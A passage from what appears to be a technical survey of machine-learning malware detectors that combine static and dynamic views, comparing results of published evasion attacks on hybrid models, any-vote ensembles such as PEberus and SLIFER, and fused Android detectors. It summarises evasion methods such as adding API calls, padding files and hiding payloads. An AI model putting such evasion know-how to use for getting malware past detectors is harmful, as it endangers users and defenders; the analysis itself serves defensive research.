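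The weakness of the API view is more surprising. *Trident* (2026) gives the usual argument for dynamic analysis, that an attacker can easily disguise a file but finds it much harder to change what the malware does and still achieve the intended harm. The API attack avoided that difficulty by adding calls and leaving the harmful ones alone. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers* (Rosenberg, Elovici and colleagues, 2018) points out that in recurrent networks such as LSTMs, the effect of a malicious call depends on its context, so extra calls around it can change the classification.

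Using an LSTM also made the API-only detector easy to evade. On the full dataset, the 2017 attack evaded an LSTM 99.99% of the time and logistic regression, a linear model, 69.73% of the time. The linear model was much less accurate on unmodified files (89.22% against 98.26%), and the attack may have suited it less. Still, it kept 30% of its detections, more than the hybrid kept when the attack changed both views, so the hybrid's advantage over the API-only detector may not extend to every API-only design.

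Dynamic features are not always easier to attack than static ones. For Android, *Detection and robustness evaluation of android malware classifiers* (Visaggio, 2021) reports that models trained on dynamic features resisted evasion better than models trained on static features, and that some of the static models misclassified every altered sample.

### The same hybrid under a different attack

Rosenberg and colleagues (2018) used the same hybrid design and data with a different attack, again on each view alone and on both together.

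| Detector | View attacked | Attack success rate | Detected malware still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| API calls only | API calls | 89.67% | 10.33% |
| Strings only | Strings | 88.31% | 11.69% |
| Hybrid | API calls | 23.76% | 76.24% |
| Hybrid | Strings | 28.25% | 71.75% |
| Hybrid | Both | 90.06% | 9.94% |

The hybrid looks far stronger here against an attack on one view, and it resists attacks on either view about equally well. That weakens the explanation from the previous experiment, because the strings were just as informative in 2018 as in 2017. The 2018 string attack did better than the earlier one against the strings-only detector (88.31% versus 77.33%) but much worse against the hybrid (28.25% versus 68.66%). How an attack chooses its changes evidently matters as much as how heavily the detector relies on a view. The 2018 single-view results alone would therefore have greatly overstated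 the hybrid's resistance to altered strings.

When both views were attacked, the hybrid lost its advantage, keeping 9.94% of its detections, slightly less than either single-view detector. It probably still caught a little more malware than the API-only detector because it started with higher recall, but the differences are too small to rank the three with confidence. Under the more successful of the two attacks on each detector, the strings-only detector kept 11.69% of its detections, the hybrid 9.94% and the API-only detector 3.97%, the same order as in 2017.

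### How far the result reaches

The small training sample made the dynamic branch less accurate. An LSTM trained on API calls reached 98.26% accuracy with the full dataset and 92.48% with the sample. A better dynamic branch might have protected the hybrid more against altered strings, but it probably would not have helped much against an attack on both views, since the more accurate LSTM was, if anything, easier to evade.

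The data also favoured the dynamic view because it left out malware that checks for a sandbox. Some of that malware would have stayed idle, leaving the API branch nothing to detect. The programs date from 2017 or earlier, and both Windows malware and the software that records its behaviour have changed since.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested one way of combining the two views. They write that other types of classifier gave similar results but don't report the figures, so we can't tell whether the strings-only detector also did better in those tests. The test set held about 3,000 malicious programs, so the five-point gap between the hybrid and the strings-only detector is about 150 programs. The choice of test files can't explain a gap that large, but retraining the same networks could change it by an unknown amount.

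The altered programs were more realistic than those in many such experiments. In the main API experiment, the team compared 18,000 programs before and after the attack and found that the original calls still occurred in the same order with the same results, though this check covers only what the sandbox recorded.

Neither experiment included a hardened single-view detector. A monotone strings-only detector would have kept every detection under the string attack, because that attack only added strings. It would probably catch less unmodified malware than the hybrid, but it would have needed a recall of only 18% to match the hybrid under the 2017 attack on both views. Packing the file to hide the malware's own strings could still defeat it.

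### Few tests of the same kind since

Other teams have rarely attacked both the static and the dynamic view of a fused Windows detector. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, attribute this to a lack of tools. Stable open-source tools exist for attacking static detectors, but they know of nothing comparable for dynamic ones. The published methods lack public code, change only feature lists, or depend on obsolete platforms such as Cuckoo, the sandbox Rosenberg's team used, which has been unmaintained since 2021. Their own detector runs static and dynamic components in sequence, and they attacked only the static ones, so they expect their robustness figures to be optimistic.

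Other recent studies do not run the same test. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) changes the list of functions that a Windows program imports, but leaves detectors that combine static and dynamic features to future research. Howard and colleagues also leave attacks on their four-view detector to later work.

There is a little more evidence on Android. *DMLDroid* reports finding no rigorous earlier test of multimodal Android detectors against evasion attacks, but Rafiq, Aslam and colleagues had attacked their own, HybriDroid, in *On Impact of Adversarial Evasion Attacks on ML-based Android Malware Classifier* (2022). HybriDroid was up to 99.2% accurate on a balanced set of 36,000 apps. The researchers tried imitating benign apps, removing features, and removing some features while adding others, and concluded that such classifiers are highly vulnerable. This fits the Windows results, but it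 does not establish whether a detector built on either kind of feature alone would have resisted the attacks better.

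## PEberus: several static detectors and an any-vote

An any-vote, which Rosenberg and colleagues did not test, catches at least as much malware under attack as its best component. It may catch much more if the components miss different files, but it also raises all their false alarms.

PEberus, a static detector for Windows programs, used this idea against human attackers. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team built it for the 2020 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, where it placed first among the defences. Two of its developers, Daniel Arp and Konrad Rieck, had also worked on Drebin.

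### The competition

The 2019 competition gave attackers full access to three malware models, and several contestants evaded all three at once. For 2020, the sponsors added a challenge for defenders and stopped letting attackers see inside the models, according to Microsoft's *Machine learning security evasion competition 2020 invites researchers to defend and attack* (2020).

A defence qualified if it flagged at most 1% of benign files and at least 90% of malware, and took at most five seconds per file. Five seconds leaves little time to run a program and watch it, so the limit favoured static analysis. In the second phase, from 6 August to 18 September, attackers tried to get 50 malware samples past the detectors. They could submit altered files as queries, but the detectors returned only "malicious" or "benign", with no score to show whether a change had helped. A sandbox then ran the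 final versions to check that they still worked.

CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports that about 60 people registered, but only two submitted a valid defence. The organisers supplied a third detector, a decision-tree model trained on the EMBER dataset. They chose malware that all three detectors caught in its original form, so the evasion rate in this contest equals the attack success rate. Five attackers got at least one working sample past at least one detector.

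During the last five days of the competition, a bug in the functionality check made the system accept every submission as working, even programs that crashed. The organisers later corrected the ranking, and the apparent winner lost first place.

### EMBER, the common starting point

*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) is a public dataset for training static Windows malware detectors. It contains features from 1.1 million files, of which 400,000 are labeled malicious and 400,000 benign. Copyright often protects benign programs, so Anderson and Roth could not share them and instead published eight groups of features describing each file.

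| Feature group | What it records |
|---|---|
| General information | File size, number of imported and exported functions, presence of a signature |
| Headers | Target machine, timestamp, versions of the tools that built the file |
| Imports | System libraries and functions that the program requests |
| Exports | Functions that the file offers to other programs |
| Sections | Name, size and randomness of each section |
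| Byte histogram | How often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs |
| Byte-entropy histogram | Which byte values occur in ordered stretches of the file and which in random-looking ones |
| Strings | Number and length of strings, and counts of file paths, web addresses and registry keys |

Software turns these groups into a list of 2,351 numbers for each file. A program can import any of a huge number of functions, so EMBER assigns their names to 1,024 slots by a fixed rule, and several functions may share a slot. Drebin instead gives each function its own position.

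An attacker can change several of the eight feature groups at once, since adding bytes to a file alters its size, both histograms, and often its string counts.

Anderson and Roth's baseline, a set of 100 small decision trees, caught 98.2% of the test malware at a 1% false positive rate and about 93% at 0.1%. MalConv, the neural network that takes in raw bytes, caught 97.3% and 92.2% at those rates. The files were fairly easy to classify because Anderson and Roth kept only malware that more than 40 antivirus products had flagged and benign files that none had.

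In the benchmark by Ponte and colleagues, the tree model trained on EMBER features ranked first overall among 30 static detectors. It also performed best over time, with an average F1 of 0.78 on files from 2019 to 2022 after training on files from 2017 or earlier. The successor dataset, described in *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), covers 3.2 million files in six formats and extends the feature list to 2,568 numbers.

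### The components of PEberus

PEberus combines three lines of defence: several classifiers, checks on the structure of the file, and a record of what attackers have already submitted.

Four of the classifiers use versions of the EMBER feature set. They can disagree, so a file that evades one may not evade the others. But they all rely on the same kind of static features, so their errors are likely to overlap.

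A fifth model looks for byte patterns and is monotone, which makes up for the EMBER models' weakness to padding.

PEberus also uses signatures, which still match a known byte pattern no matter how much harmless material surrounds it. Signatures recognize only some malware, but they can still contribute because PEberus flags a file when any one component does.

The structural checks look for unused areas of a file. Windows ignores some parts of a program file when it loads the program, but a classifier that reads the whole file still counts them. Quiring and colleagues call this mismatch the semantic gap. An attacker can use it to change the classifier's input without changing what the computer runs, and the checks treat signs of such misuse as evidence in their own right.

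The last component keeps a record of earlier queries. An attacker who receives only yes-or-no answers has to learn by submitting one altered version of a file after another, and those versions tend to resemble each other. The record makes it possible to detect this resemblance. This protection suits a contest or an online scanning service, but it does much less against an attacker who can test files on a private copy of the detector.

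The any-vote also helps the defender by hiding which component flagged a file. As long as PEberus still flagged the file, the attacker got the same answer whether a change had fooled three classifiers or none.

### What got through

Of the altered samples that passed validation, 23% evaded PEberus. The rates for the other two detectors were 58% and 94%.

PEberus clearly won, but the comparison is weak evidence about whether more views make a detector harder to evade, because neither competitor was a single-view version of PEberus. The organisers' EMBER model already combined eight groups of features, and the rival entry was another team's design. Part of PEberus's lead may also come from secrecy, since every contestant had a copy of the EMBER model to study, while only the developers of the other two detectors knew how they worked.

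The attackers' success also varied widely. One team, Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin of the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, got all 50 of its samples past PEberus. If each of the five attackers contributed 50 valid samples, the overall evasion rate of 23% means that about 58 of 250 samples got through. The other four attackers would then account for about eight evasions out of 200 samples, or 4%. This is a rough estimate, since the attackers may not have contributed equally, but it suggests that PEberus was strong against most of them.

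The team succeeded by hiding the malicious payload so that it was not visible in the file. The EMBER models, the byte-pattern model and the signatures all depend on the file's contents, so this removed evidence that all of them needed. The monotone model offered no special protection, because its guarantee covers only added content. More static components would have helped only if one of them could detect the hiding itself. The obvious remedy is to run the program, and SLIFER, another Windows detector, adds emulation to its static models for that reason.

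The same team got the maximum score in the attacker challenge, so all 50 of its samples evaded all three detectors. It had one advantage over its rivals because it had also written the second-placed defence, but it had no inside knowledge of PEberus.

CUJO AI later submitted ten of the original samples and their winning altered versions to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. On average, 79% of the products flagged an original and 62% flagged its altered version. Most commercial products still caught programs that every component of PEberus had missed. CUJO AI cautions that comparisons based on VirusTotal have known limits. A company that acted on any single alarm from dozens of products would get too many false alarms.

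Human attackers also seem to have been more effective against the EMBER model than automated attacks are. Its evasion rate in the contest was at least 58%, while the EMBER tree model in Ponte and colleagues' benchmark had a robustness score of 0.80 out of 1. The two measures differ, and the benchmark deliberately excluded malware that hides its payload by packing, a common technique.

The 2021 contest shows why it matters whether evasion is counted by submitted file or by malware sample. Six defences qualified, and attackers submitted almost 90,000 altered files. According to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021), the best defences missed fewer than 0.2% of these files. Yet the top attackers each got between 25 and 32 malware samples past every defence. The percentage counts every failed attempt, so an attacker who tries 100 versions of a program and succeeds only with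 the last has an evasion rate of 1%, even though the program got past the detector.

### The arithmetic of an any-vote

Suppose an attacker can evade each of three detectors 30% of the time. If the detectors fail independently, a malicious program gets past all three 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they always fail on the same programs, the rate is 30%, and two of the detectors add nothing. If no program evades all three, the rate is zero. The combined evasion rate therefore can't be calculated from the separate rates alone.

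Most real cases lie in between. Suppose 10% of malware hides its contents so well that no static detector can catch it, and the three detectors fail independently on the rest. If each detector misses 30% of malware overall, it misses about 22% of the remaining 90%. The chance of evading all three is then 10% + 90% × 0.22³, or about 11%. With ten such detectors it would still be about 10%, because adding detectors quickly reduces the independent misses but doesn't help with malware that none of them can catch.

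If three detectors each flag 0.5% of benign files, an any-vote flags between 0.5% and 1.5% of them, depending on how much the detectors' errors overlap. Independent errors help an any-vote catch malware but also make it flag more benign files. With independent errors, a majority vote would flag fewer than one benign file in 10,000, but an attacker would evade it 21.6% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the any-vote.

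The contest allowed at most 1% false positives, and PEberus's components had to share that allowance. PEberus has eight components if the signatures, the structural checks and the memory each count as one. If their false alarms never coincided, the average component could flag only 0.125% of benign files. Stricter thresholds make each component miss more malware. For example, Anderson and Roth's baseline lost about five percentage points of detection when its false positive rate was tightened from 1% to 0.1%. A new component is therefore worth adding only if it adds more detections than the existing ones would gain from using its share of the false alarms.

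### How often detectors fail together

The hope that different detectors miss different malware predates these contests. *Diversity for Security*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, reports an analysis of 32 antivirus products and 1,599 malware samples that suggested significant gains from using more than one product.

In later data, detectors' errors overlap considerably even without an attacker. The four Windows detectors in *Transferable Cost-Aware Security Policy Implementation for Malware Detection Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) were unanimously correct on 73% of files and unanimously wrong on 0.65%. If their errors were independent, that 73% would imply that all four were wrong on at most about 0.003% of files. The observed rate is roughly 200 times as high because some files are hard for all four detectors.

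Joyce and colleagues collected extreme cases of this. Their dataset includes 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products all missed at first, and that at least five unrelated products flagged a month or more later. If each product independently missed half of all new malware, the chance of all 70 missing a given file would be about one in 10²¹. An any-vote over all of these products would still have missed these files on their first day.

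Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, tested an any-vote against attacks. They combined MalConv with a fuzzy hash, which gives similar files similar fingerprints, and a random forest (many decision trees that vote) on part of the EMBER features. They then altered programs to evade one detector at a time. The table shows the share of 606 malicious programs that each detector caught.

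| Detector attacked | MalConv | Random forest | Fuzzy hash | Any-vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 72.8% | 100% | 100% |
| MalConv | 39.8% | 61.9% | 97.2% | 98.7% |
| Random forest | 89.3% | 61.1% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| Fuzzy hash | 76.2% | 66.3% | 10.4% | 99.5% |

The any-vote's detection rate hardly fell. In the first two attacks, this was mostly because the fuzzy hash had fingerprints of the original test programs and only had to recognise altered copies. It would have been far less useful against new malware. The last row is better evidence that diverse detectors help. The fuzzy hash was nearly disabled there, and if the detectors had failed independently, about 43 of the 606 programs would have evaded all three. Only three did, so MalConv and the random forest evidently missed different programs.

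The any-vote raised far too many false alarms, however, flagging 40 of 101 unmodified benign files. MalConv flagged 4, the random forest 37 and the fuzzy hash none, so their false alarms barely overlapped. A majority vote flagged one and still caught 94.4% of the unmodified malware. The random forest did unusually badly on this small set, perhaps partly because it didn't use header and import features. An operator would have given it a stricter threshold, which would have reduced the false alarms but also the any-vote's recall, by an amount that can't be determined from the experiment. Salman and colleagues also aimed each attack at a single component, so their results are more like PEberus's results against its four weaker opponents than against the team that blinded all its detectors.

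### Specialised models for different attacks

Another way to make components fail on different files is to train each one against a different kind of attack. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) propose this in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, after finding that training against one attack did not help against another.

Li and colleagues studied AdvDA, a detector for Windows programs that converts each file into an image. It is drift-adaptive, meaning its operators update it regularly as malware changes. Each monthly update combined older labelled files with 500 newly labelled ones. They tested each updated detector on malware from the following month, for five months of 2024.

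The study used two kinds of attack. A feature-space attack slightly changes the image's pixel values, with full knowledge of the model. The other attack changes the program's code while preserving its behaviour, and uses only the detector's score. The study compared nine versions of the detector: one undefended, six trained against pixel changes and two trained against code changes. The table shows five of them. The recall and code-change figures are averages over false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

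| Trained against | Evaded by larger pixel changes | Evaded by code changes | Recall without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Small pixel changes | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Larger pixel changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Code changes, new malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Code changes, old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that no defence worked against both families of attack. Models trained on code changes were as vulnerable to pixel changes as the undefended model. The model trained on larger pixel changes scored 12.1% and 10.2%, but the second figure is hardly better than the 12.9% for no defence, and the results varied by about seven points or more from month to month. This model also caught 13 points less unmodified malware.

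An attack's strength depends on its target. The undefended detector resisted code changes, but the same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in a check on MalConv. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to AdvDA's image network, which responds weakly to small changes in a few places.

These success rates probably make all nine detectors look harder to evade than they are. To compare the detectors on equal terms, the researchers attacked only malware that all nine had already detected, which left between 54 and 541 programs depending on the month and threshold. One of the nine caught less than a third of all malware, so the shared set contains mostly malware that is easy to detect.

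Li and colleagues suggest running a model trained against pixel changes beside one trained against code changes and flagging a file if either model flags it, but they have not built or tested this. Their measurements allow a rough estimate for the third and fourth models in the table. A program would have to evade both models, so the pair's evasion rate can't exceed the lower of the two separate rates. That gives at most 12.1% for larger pixel changes and 5.1% for code changes. Recall on unmodified malware would be at least 70.0%. If each model flagged 0.5% of benign files, the pair could flag up to 1%.

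The forecast covers attackers who use one family of changes at a time. Li and colleagues expect a joint attack on both models to be difficult but leave testing this to future work. Both models would receive the same image of the same file, so this report classes the design as a single-view ensemble, although Li and colleagues call it multi-view. A program that hides its payload changes that image for both models at once, as it changed the file for every static component of PEberus.

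## SLIFER: signatures, static models and emulation in sequence

The team that beat PEberus hid the malicious payload from every component that examined the file, but the payload still had to run. If an attacker adds harmless content to a file without changing its instructions, the program should make the same system calls and contact the same addresses, so a detector that watches it run should be unaffected. Ponte, Trizna and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SLIFER* on a Windows detector that uses both static and dynamic analysis.

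The main drawback of dynamic analysis is the amount of computing it takes. For *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) ran each program in a sandbox for up to five minutes, partly because their monitoring software more than doubled the average running time. They cite counts of over 400,000 new malicious programs a day in 2022. At five minutes each, running them all would keep about 1,400 machines busy around the clock. An emulator, which imitates part of Windows in software, needs less computing than a full sandbox, but programs fail in it more often.

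### Stopping at the first alarm

SLIFER limits the cost by trying cheap methods first. Four components examine a file in turn:

1. A set of 2,700 public signature rules. Each rule lists byte patterns or text strings, and a condition that says which combination counts as a match.
2. MalConv, the neural network that takes in raw bytes. It turns each byte of the first megabyte into a short vector, passes learned filters over the result and keeps each filter's strongest response. A final layer converts the responses into a probability. That layer can give a response a negative weight, so added content can lower the score.
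3. The tree model trained on EMBER features.
4. Nebula, a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models). It takes in a report of what the program did in an emulator, after software has filtered out irrelevant details such as memory addresses.

SLIFER stops as soon as one component raises an alarm, so it flags a file if any component would. The order of the components therefore affects only the running time.

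If a component can't analyse a file, SLIFER passes it to the next one. This can happen when the emulator doesn't support a function that the program calls. If no component raises an alarm, SLIFER labels the file benign. Many studies discard files they can't analyse, which an antivirus product can't do.

### Detection without an attack

Ponte and colleagues used two test sets. The table shows results on the newer one, which holds 17,500 malicious and 10,000 benign programs from April 2022.

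| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Files with analysis errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 34% | 0.9% | 0% |
| MalConv | 74% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Tree model | 75% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| Nebula | 41% | 0.8% | 45% |
| SLIFER without Nebula | 88% | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| SLIFER | 89% | 6.4% | 20% |

SLIFER's detection rate was 14 percentage points higher than the tree model's, but it raised more than 20 times as many false alarms. The false positive rates of the signatures, MalConv and the tree model add up to 6.0%, and the three combined had a rate of 5.8%, so their false alarms barely overlapped.

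SLIFER did not outperform the tree model at similar false positive rates, although Ponte and colleagues conclude that it outperforms the single models. When they retuned the thresholds, the tree model alone caught 95% of the malware in the newer set at a false positive rate of 7.1%, and SLIFER caught 92% at 6.1%. Under the any-vote, MalConv seems to have taken up much of the false positive allowance, which the tree model could have used to catch more malware. Either detector would need much stricter thresholds to meet the 1% limit of the PEberus contest.

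Emulation added little. On the newer set, it raised recall by one percentage point and the false positive rate by 0.6 points. On the older set, from before 2018, recall stayed at 94% and the false positive rate rose from 2.5% to 4.1%. The clearest gain was on keyloggers (programs that record what a user types), where recall rose from 43% to 52%.

Part of the problem is that the emulator failed on so many files. Treating the failures as malware would have raised SLIFER's recall on the newer set to 96%, but it would also have raised the false positive rate to 26%, because many of those files were benign. Labelling them benign is the better policy, although Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that it gives malware a way to evade detection.

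The time saved also depends on the mix of files. SLIFER took an average of 0.2 seconds on malicious programs, because an early component usually caught them. Benign programs went through all four components and took 6.3 seconds on average, compared with 0.34 seconds without emulation. Ponte and colleagues call the overhead negligible, which is fair for malware. But most programs an antivirus product examines are benign, and SLIFER would have to emulate nearly all of the benign ones.

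### What the attacks got past

Ponte and colleagues tested robustness on 1,000 malicious programs from the newer set that the tree model had caught. To lower the tree model's score, they added non-executable content from benign programs, either as new sections or at the end of the file. Of the altered files, 388 with new sections and 469 with appended content got past the tree model. They ran only these files through SLIFER, so the table shows how much the other components caught once the strongest one had failed.

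| Detector | Original files, sections test | After adding sections | Original files, appending test | After appending content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree model alone | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nebula alone | 47% | 45% | 45% | 44% |
| SLIFER without Nebula | 100% | 76% | 100% | 80% |
| SLIFER without signatures | 100% | 71% | 100% | 77% |
| SLIFER | 100% | 86% | 100% | 87% |

Of all 1,000 programs, the tree model missed 39% after the first attack and 47% after the second. SLIFER missed about 5% and 6%, since it also caught every file the tree model caught.

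SLIFER also did better than Nebula, whose view the attack left alone. Rosenberg and colleagues' hybrid, which summed its views, failed that test.

The comparison still favours SLIFER in two ways. First, the tree model ran at a threshold of 0.82, when 0.44 would have matched SLIFER's false positive rate. At 0.44 it would probably have caught some of the altered files, but Ponte and colleagues don't report how many. Second, they didn't include a hardened static detector. A monotone model with suitable features would have kept all its detections, since both attacks only added content.

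The attacks were not adaptive either. They targeted the tree model, and any effect on the other components was a by-product.

### Why the signatures mattered more than the emulator

Removing the signatures lowered SLIFER's detection rate by 15 points in the first attack and 10 in the second. Removing Nebula lowered it by 10 and 7 points, respectively. After retuning, SLIFER caught 88% of the altered files in the first attack and 89% in the second. The signatures and Nebula then contributed about equally, though Nebula added slightly more in the second attack.

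Ponte and colleagues say that signatures helped against the first attack because the attack left traces. The borrowed content sometimes carried marks that the rules associate with malware, such as traces of a scripting language or a packer that malware authors favour. One of the supposedly benign programs may itself have been malicious. Some altered files therefore matched a rule that the original malware did not.

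By their own counts, this seems to explain only part of the effect. The attack created new matches in 20 of the 388 files. Without the signatures, SLIFER would have missed about 58 more files, so at least 38 of those must have matched a rule before the attack too. In the second attack, altered files matched only rules that the originals had matched, so the signatures' entire contribution came from matches that existed before the attack.

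The result may not generalize. An attacker who tested files against the rules would probably avoid leaving new traces. The old matches are harder to remove because the attacker would have to change the malware's own content, but they may be less common in other malware. The tree model had caught all the malware in this test, and signatures, which caught only 34% on the full set, may also have covered it unusually well.

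Some rules failed because the added content pushed some files over a size limit, which rule authors sometimes include to avoid false alarms. In the second attack, two of the 469 files escaped the signatures completely this way. Adding a size limit to a byte-pattern rule means the rule is no longer monotone, because added content can then switch it off. The effect was small here, but Ponte and colleagues didn't design the attack to exploit it.

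The added content was not executable, so it should not have changed Nebula's scores. Some scores did change, however, and Nebula missed a few files it had previously caught. Ponte and colleagues traced two causes in the emulator. Calls that return the time or a thread's identity gave different values from one run to the next, so even an unmodified program could get a different score when emulated twice. The emulator also seems to name each file after its hash, which changes whenever the file does, and some programs look up their own name. The recorded behaviour therefore differed although the instructions were the same.

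The net loss was one or two points, close to what the theory predicts. With retuned thresholds, Nebula's detection rate stayed at 55% in the first attack and rose from 52% to 54% in the second. Five programs that had failed in the emulator before the first attack ran successfully afterwards. These small shifts in both directions look more like noise than evasion.

Nebula was almost immune to attack, but it detected less than half of this malware to begin with. About 35% of the files failed in the emulator, both before and after the attack. Most of the files that Nebula did catch had also triggered the signatures or MalConv, so it added only 10 points to SLIFER in the first attack.

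MalConv's contribution is harder to isolate because Ponte and colleagues didn't test SLIFER without it. In the first attack, SLIFER without signatures caught 71% of the files. Nebula can account for at most 45 points of that, so MalConv caught at least 26% of the files.

### What a full sandbox adds

Dynamic analysis might have been more useful with a better way of running programs. Dambra and colleagues used a full Windows sandbox with countermeasures against malware that tries to detect sandboxes. Their main dataset has 67,000 malicious programs, 100 from each of 670 families, and 16,611 benign ones.

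A random forest trained on static and dynamic features, joined into one long list, had an F1 score of 94.8 out of 100. This was slightly lower than the 95.7 with static features alone. The score was 92.6 with dynamic features alone.

Results varied by family. The dynamic model caught every sample in 69% of the families, compared with 36% for the static model, but it missed every sample in at least ten families. The static model caught 40% of the samples in its worst family. Some malware did little in the sandbox. In more than half of the families, an average of 77% of samples lacked some of the file, registry, service and process data that the dynamic model relied on most. The results probably still overstate the dynamic model's performance, because Dambra and colleagues dropped programs that showed no behaviour.

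Dynamic features did better on malware from families missing from the training data. Dambra and colleagues tested their models on 18,000 programs from 1,500 new families. They repeated the test with unbalanced training data, in which some families had many samples and others only one.

| Training data | Static | Dynamic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced across families | 81.5% | 89.8% | 90.8% |
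| Unbalanced | 65.3% | 85.5% | 63.7% |

Every program in this test was malicious, so the figures are recall. With balanced training data, the combined model did about as well as the better of the static and dynamic models. With unbalanced data, its recall was 22 points below the dynamic model's and slightly below the static model's, even though no attacker was involved. The random forest had evidence that would have identified the new families, but it relied on static features that no longer helped.

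Packing hurt the static model less than the usual argument for dynamic analysis assumes. At least 22% of the malware used a known packer, yet families with more packed samples were no harder for the static model to detect. Dambra and colleagues explain that common packers leave parts of the file untouched, and that a model can recognise those parts even if an analyst can't work out what the program does. They warn that newer tools could target static models. They suggest that dynamic features might make a detector more robust to obfuscation, but they didn't test this.

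### Quo Vadis, which learns combinations

SLIFER can't catch a program that each component scores as only slightly suspicious, but a model that combines several views of the program before deciding can. *Quo Vadis*, by Trizna (2022), who later co-wrote the SLIFER paper, combines three views of a Windows program: the file path from which it ran, the system calls it made in an emulator, and its EMBER features.

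A separate neural network condenses each view, and another network turns their concatenated outputs into one score. On files collected three months after the training data, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the static network detected 56.9% of the malware, the file path network 33.3% and the system call network 33.9%. All three together detected 86.3%.

The gain was more than an any-vote could have provided. At an even stricter setting, the file path network caught 33.3% and the system call network 10.2%, so an any-vote over the two could have caught at most 43.5%, while the model that combined them caught 77.4%. Trizna's explanation is that a system call sequence and a file path may each be common in benign software but rarely occur together except in malware. The size of the gain is uncertain because Trizna sets that threshold at one false alarm in 100,000 and the test set has only 10,000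 benign files, so a single unusual benign file could shift the result.

The emulator took an average of 12.2 seconds per program. In Ponte and colleagues' comparison on the 2022 files, Quo Vadis caught 80% of the malware at a false positive rate of 0.9%, a better balance than SLIFER's before retuning.

Trizna's paper doesn't test the model under attack, and the project's code repository still lists such a test as work to be done. The repository does contain a small example of how much one view can matter. Trizna scored the same malicious program under two file paths, one in a user's downloads folder and one belonging to a standard Windows program. The combined score was 0.9997 with the first path and 0.039 with the second, while the system call score stayed at 0.965 and the static score at 0.036. Changing the Windows calculator's path to a suspicious one raised its score from almost 0 to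 0.55.

The example has only two programs, so it can't give an attack success rate, but it shows a drawback of learning combinations of features. If the model treats a system call sequence as evidence of malware only when the path is also suspicious, changing the path makes both useless as evidence. The same property lets the model avoid false alarms on benign programs with unusual behaviour. Flagging a program when any of its separate scores passed 0.5 would have caught the malicious one, because its system call score stayed high. At the strict thresholds needed to keep false alarms low, this rule might have missed it.

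### A weak view and an attacked view

When emulation fails, a detector has little or no evidence from one view, whereas an attack gives it misleading evidence. A fused model can therefore handle missing evidence well and still be easy to evade.

In the earlier example of a hybrid that sums its views, a malicious program gets 3 from the static view and 2 from the dynamic view, and the detector flags any total above 0. If the program does nothing in the sandbox, the dynamic term may be close to 0, but the total of about 3 still triggers an alarm. If an attacker makes the recorded behaviour look strongly benign, the dynamic term may fall to −4, which brings the total to −1, and the detector misses the program.

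*One Space, Two Views* (Karbab, November 2026) trained one language model on two descriptions of each of 36,276 Android apps: a list of the system functions the app refers to and a log of its behaviour in a sandbox. The model learned similar representations for the two descriptions of an app, so a classifier trained on one type of description could also score the other. To test the effect of missing evidence, Karbab removed most of one description from the test apps and measured AUC, where random guessing gives 0.5.

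| What remained of the weakened view | Weakened view alone | Intact view alone | Both views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sandbox events | 0.680 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| 10% of the function list | 0.879 | 0.978 | 0.973 |

The fused model lost almost no performance, even though it had not been trained on weakened views. It also performed well when a view was naturally weak. For apps with ten or fewer sandbox events, the dynamic view alone had an AUC of 0.894, while the fused model had 0.991. The same language model without the extra training was less robust, and fusing its views gave 0.917 and 0.901 in the two tests in the table.

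In both rows the fused model scored slightly below the intact view alone, so even here the weakened view did a little harm. The harm was small because Karbab removed entries at random, which left the model's representation of an app nearly identical to the original even with half of the function list gone. An attacker would choose changes for their effect on the score, and could add entries as well as remove them, as in the string attack on Rosenberg and colleagues' hybrid.

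The apps also make the task easier than it would be today. Most date from 2011 to 2014, and the malicious and benign ones came from different collections. Eight simple properties, such as the length of the function list, reached an AUC of 0.930 without any of the content. Karbab checked for such shortcuts and found that the model did better than the shortcuts could explain.

Karbab expects that an attack would have to be consistent in both views to evade the fused model, but leaves adaptive attacks to future work. A second version of the model, which checks whether a sandbox log and an app belong together, gives this idea some support. It separated true pairs from random ones with an AUC of 0.983, and from mismatched pairs within the same malware family with an AUC of 0.885. A mismatch might therefore reveal that someone had altered one view. But Karbab built the check to catch logs attached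 to the wrong app, and an altered app may still match its own log better than another app's log.

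## Five ways to fuse three views of an Android app

The Windows hybrid that combined API calls with strings kept giving full weight to a view after it had been altered. A detector might do better if it could give less weight to a view that looks unreliable in a particular app. *DMLDroid* is useful for examining this idea because it fuses the same three views in five ways. Some of the methods use weights that stay fixed after training, and others compute new weights for each app.

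### What goes into each view

The manifest view records which permissions, intents and background services an app declares. The dataset contains 10,590 distinct entries, so each app is represented by 10,590 zeros and ones. Principal component analysis, which replaces overlapping columns with fewer combined ones, reduces these to 966 numbers while keeping 90% of the variation between apps. A small neural network then reduces the 966 numbers to 128. Each combined column can give some entries positive weights and others negative weights, so adding a permission may lower some of the 966 numbers. A monotone model built on them would therefore no longer guarantee that adding a permission can't lower an app's malware score.

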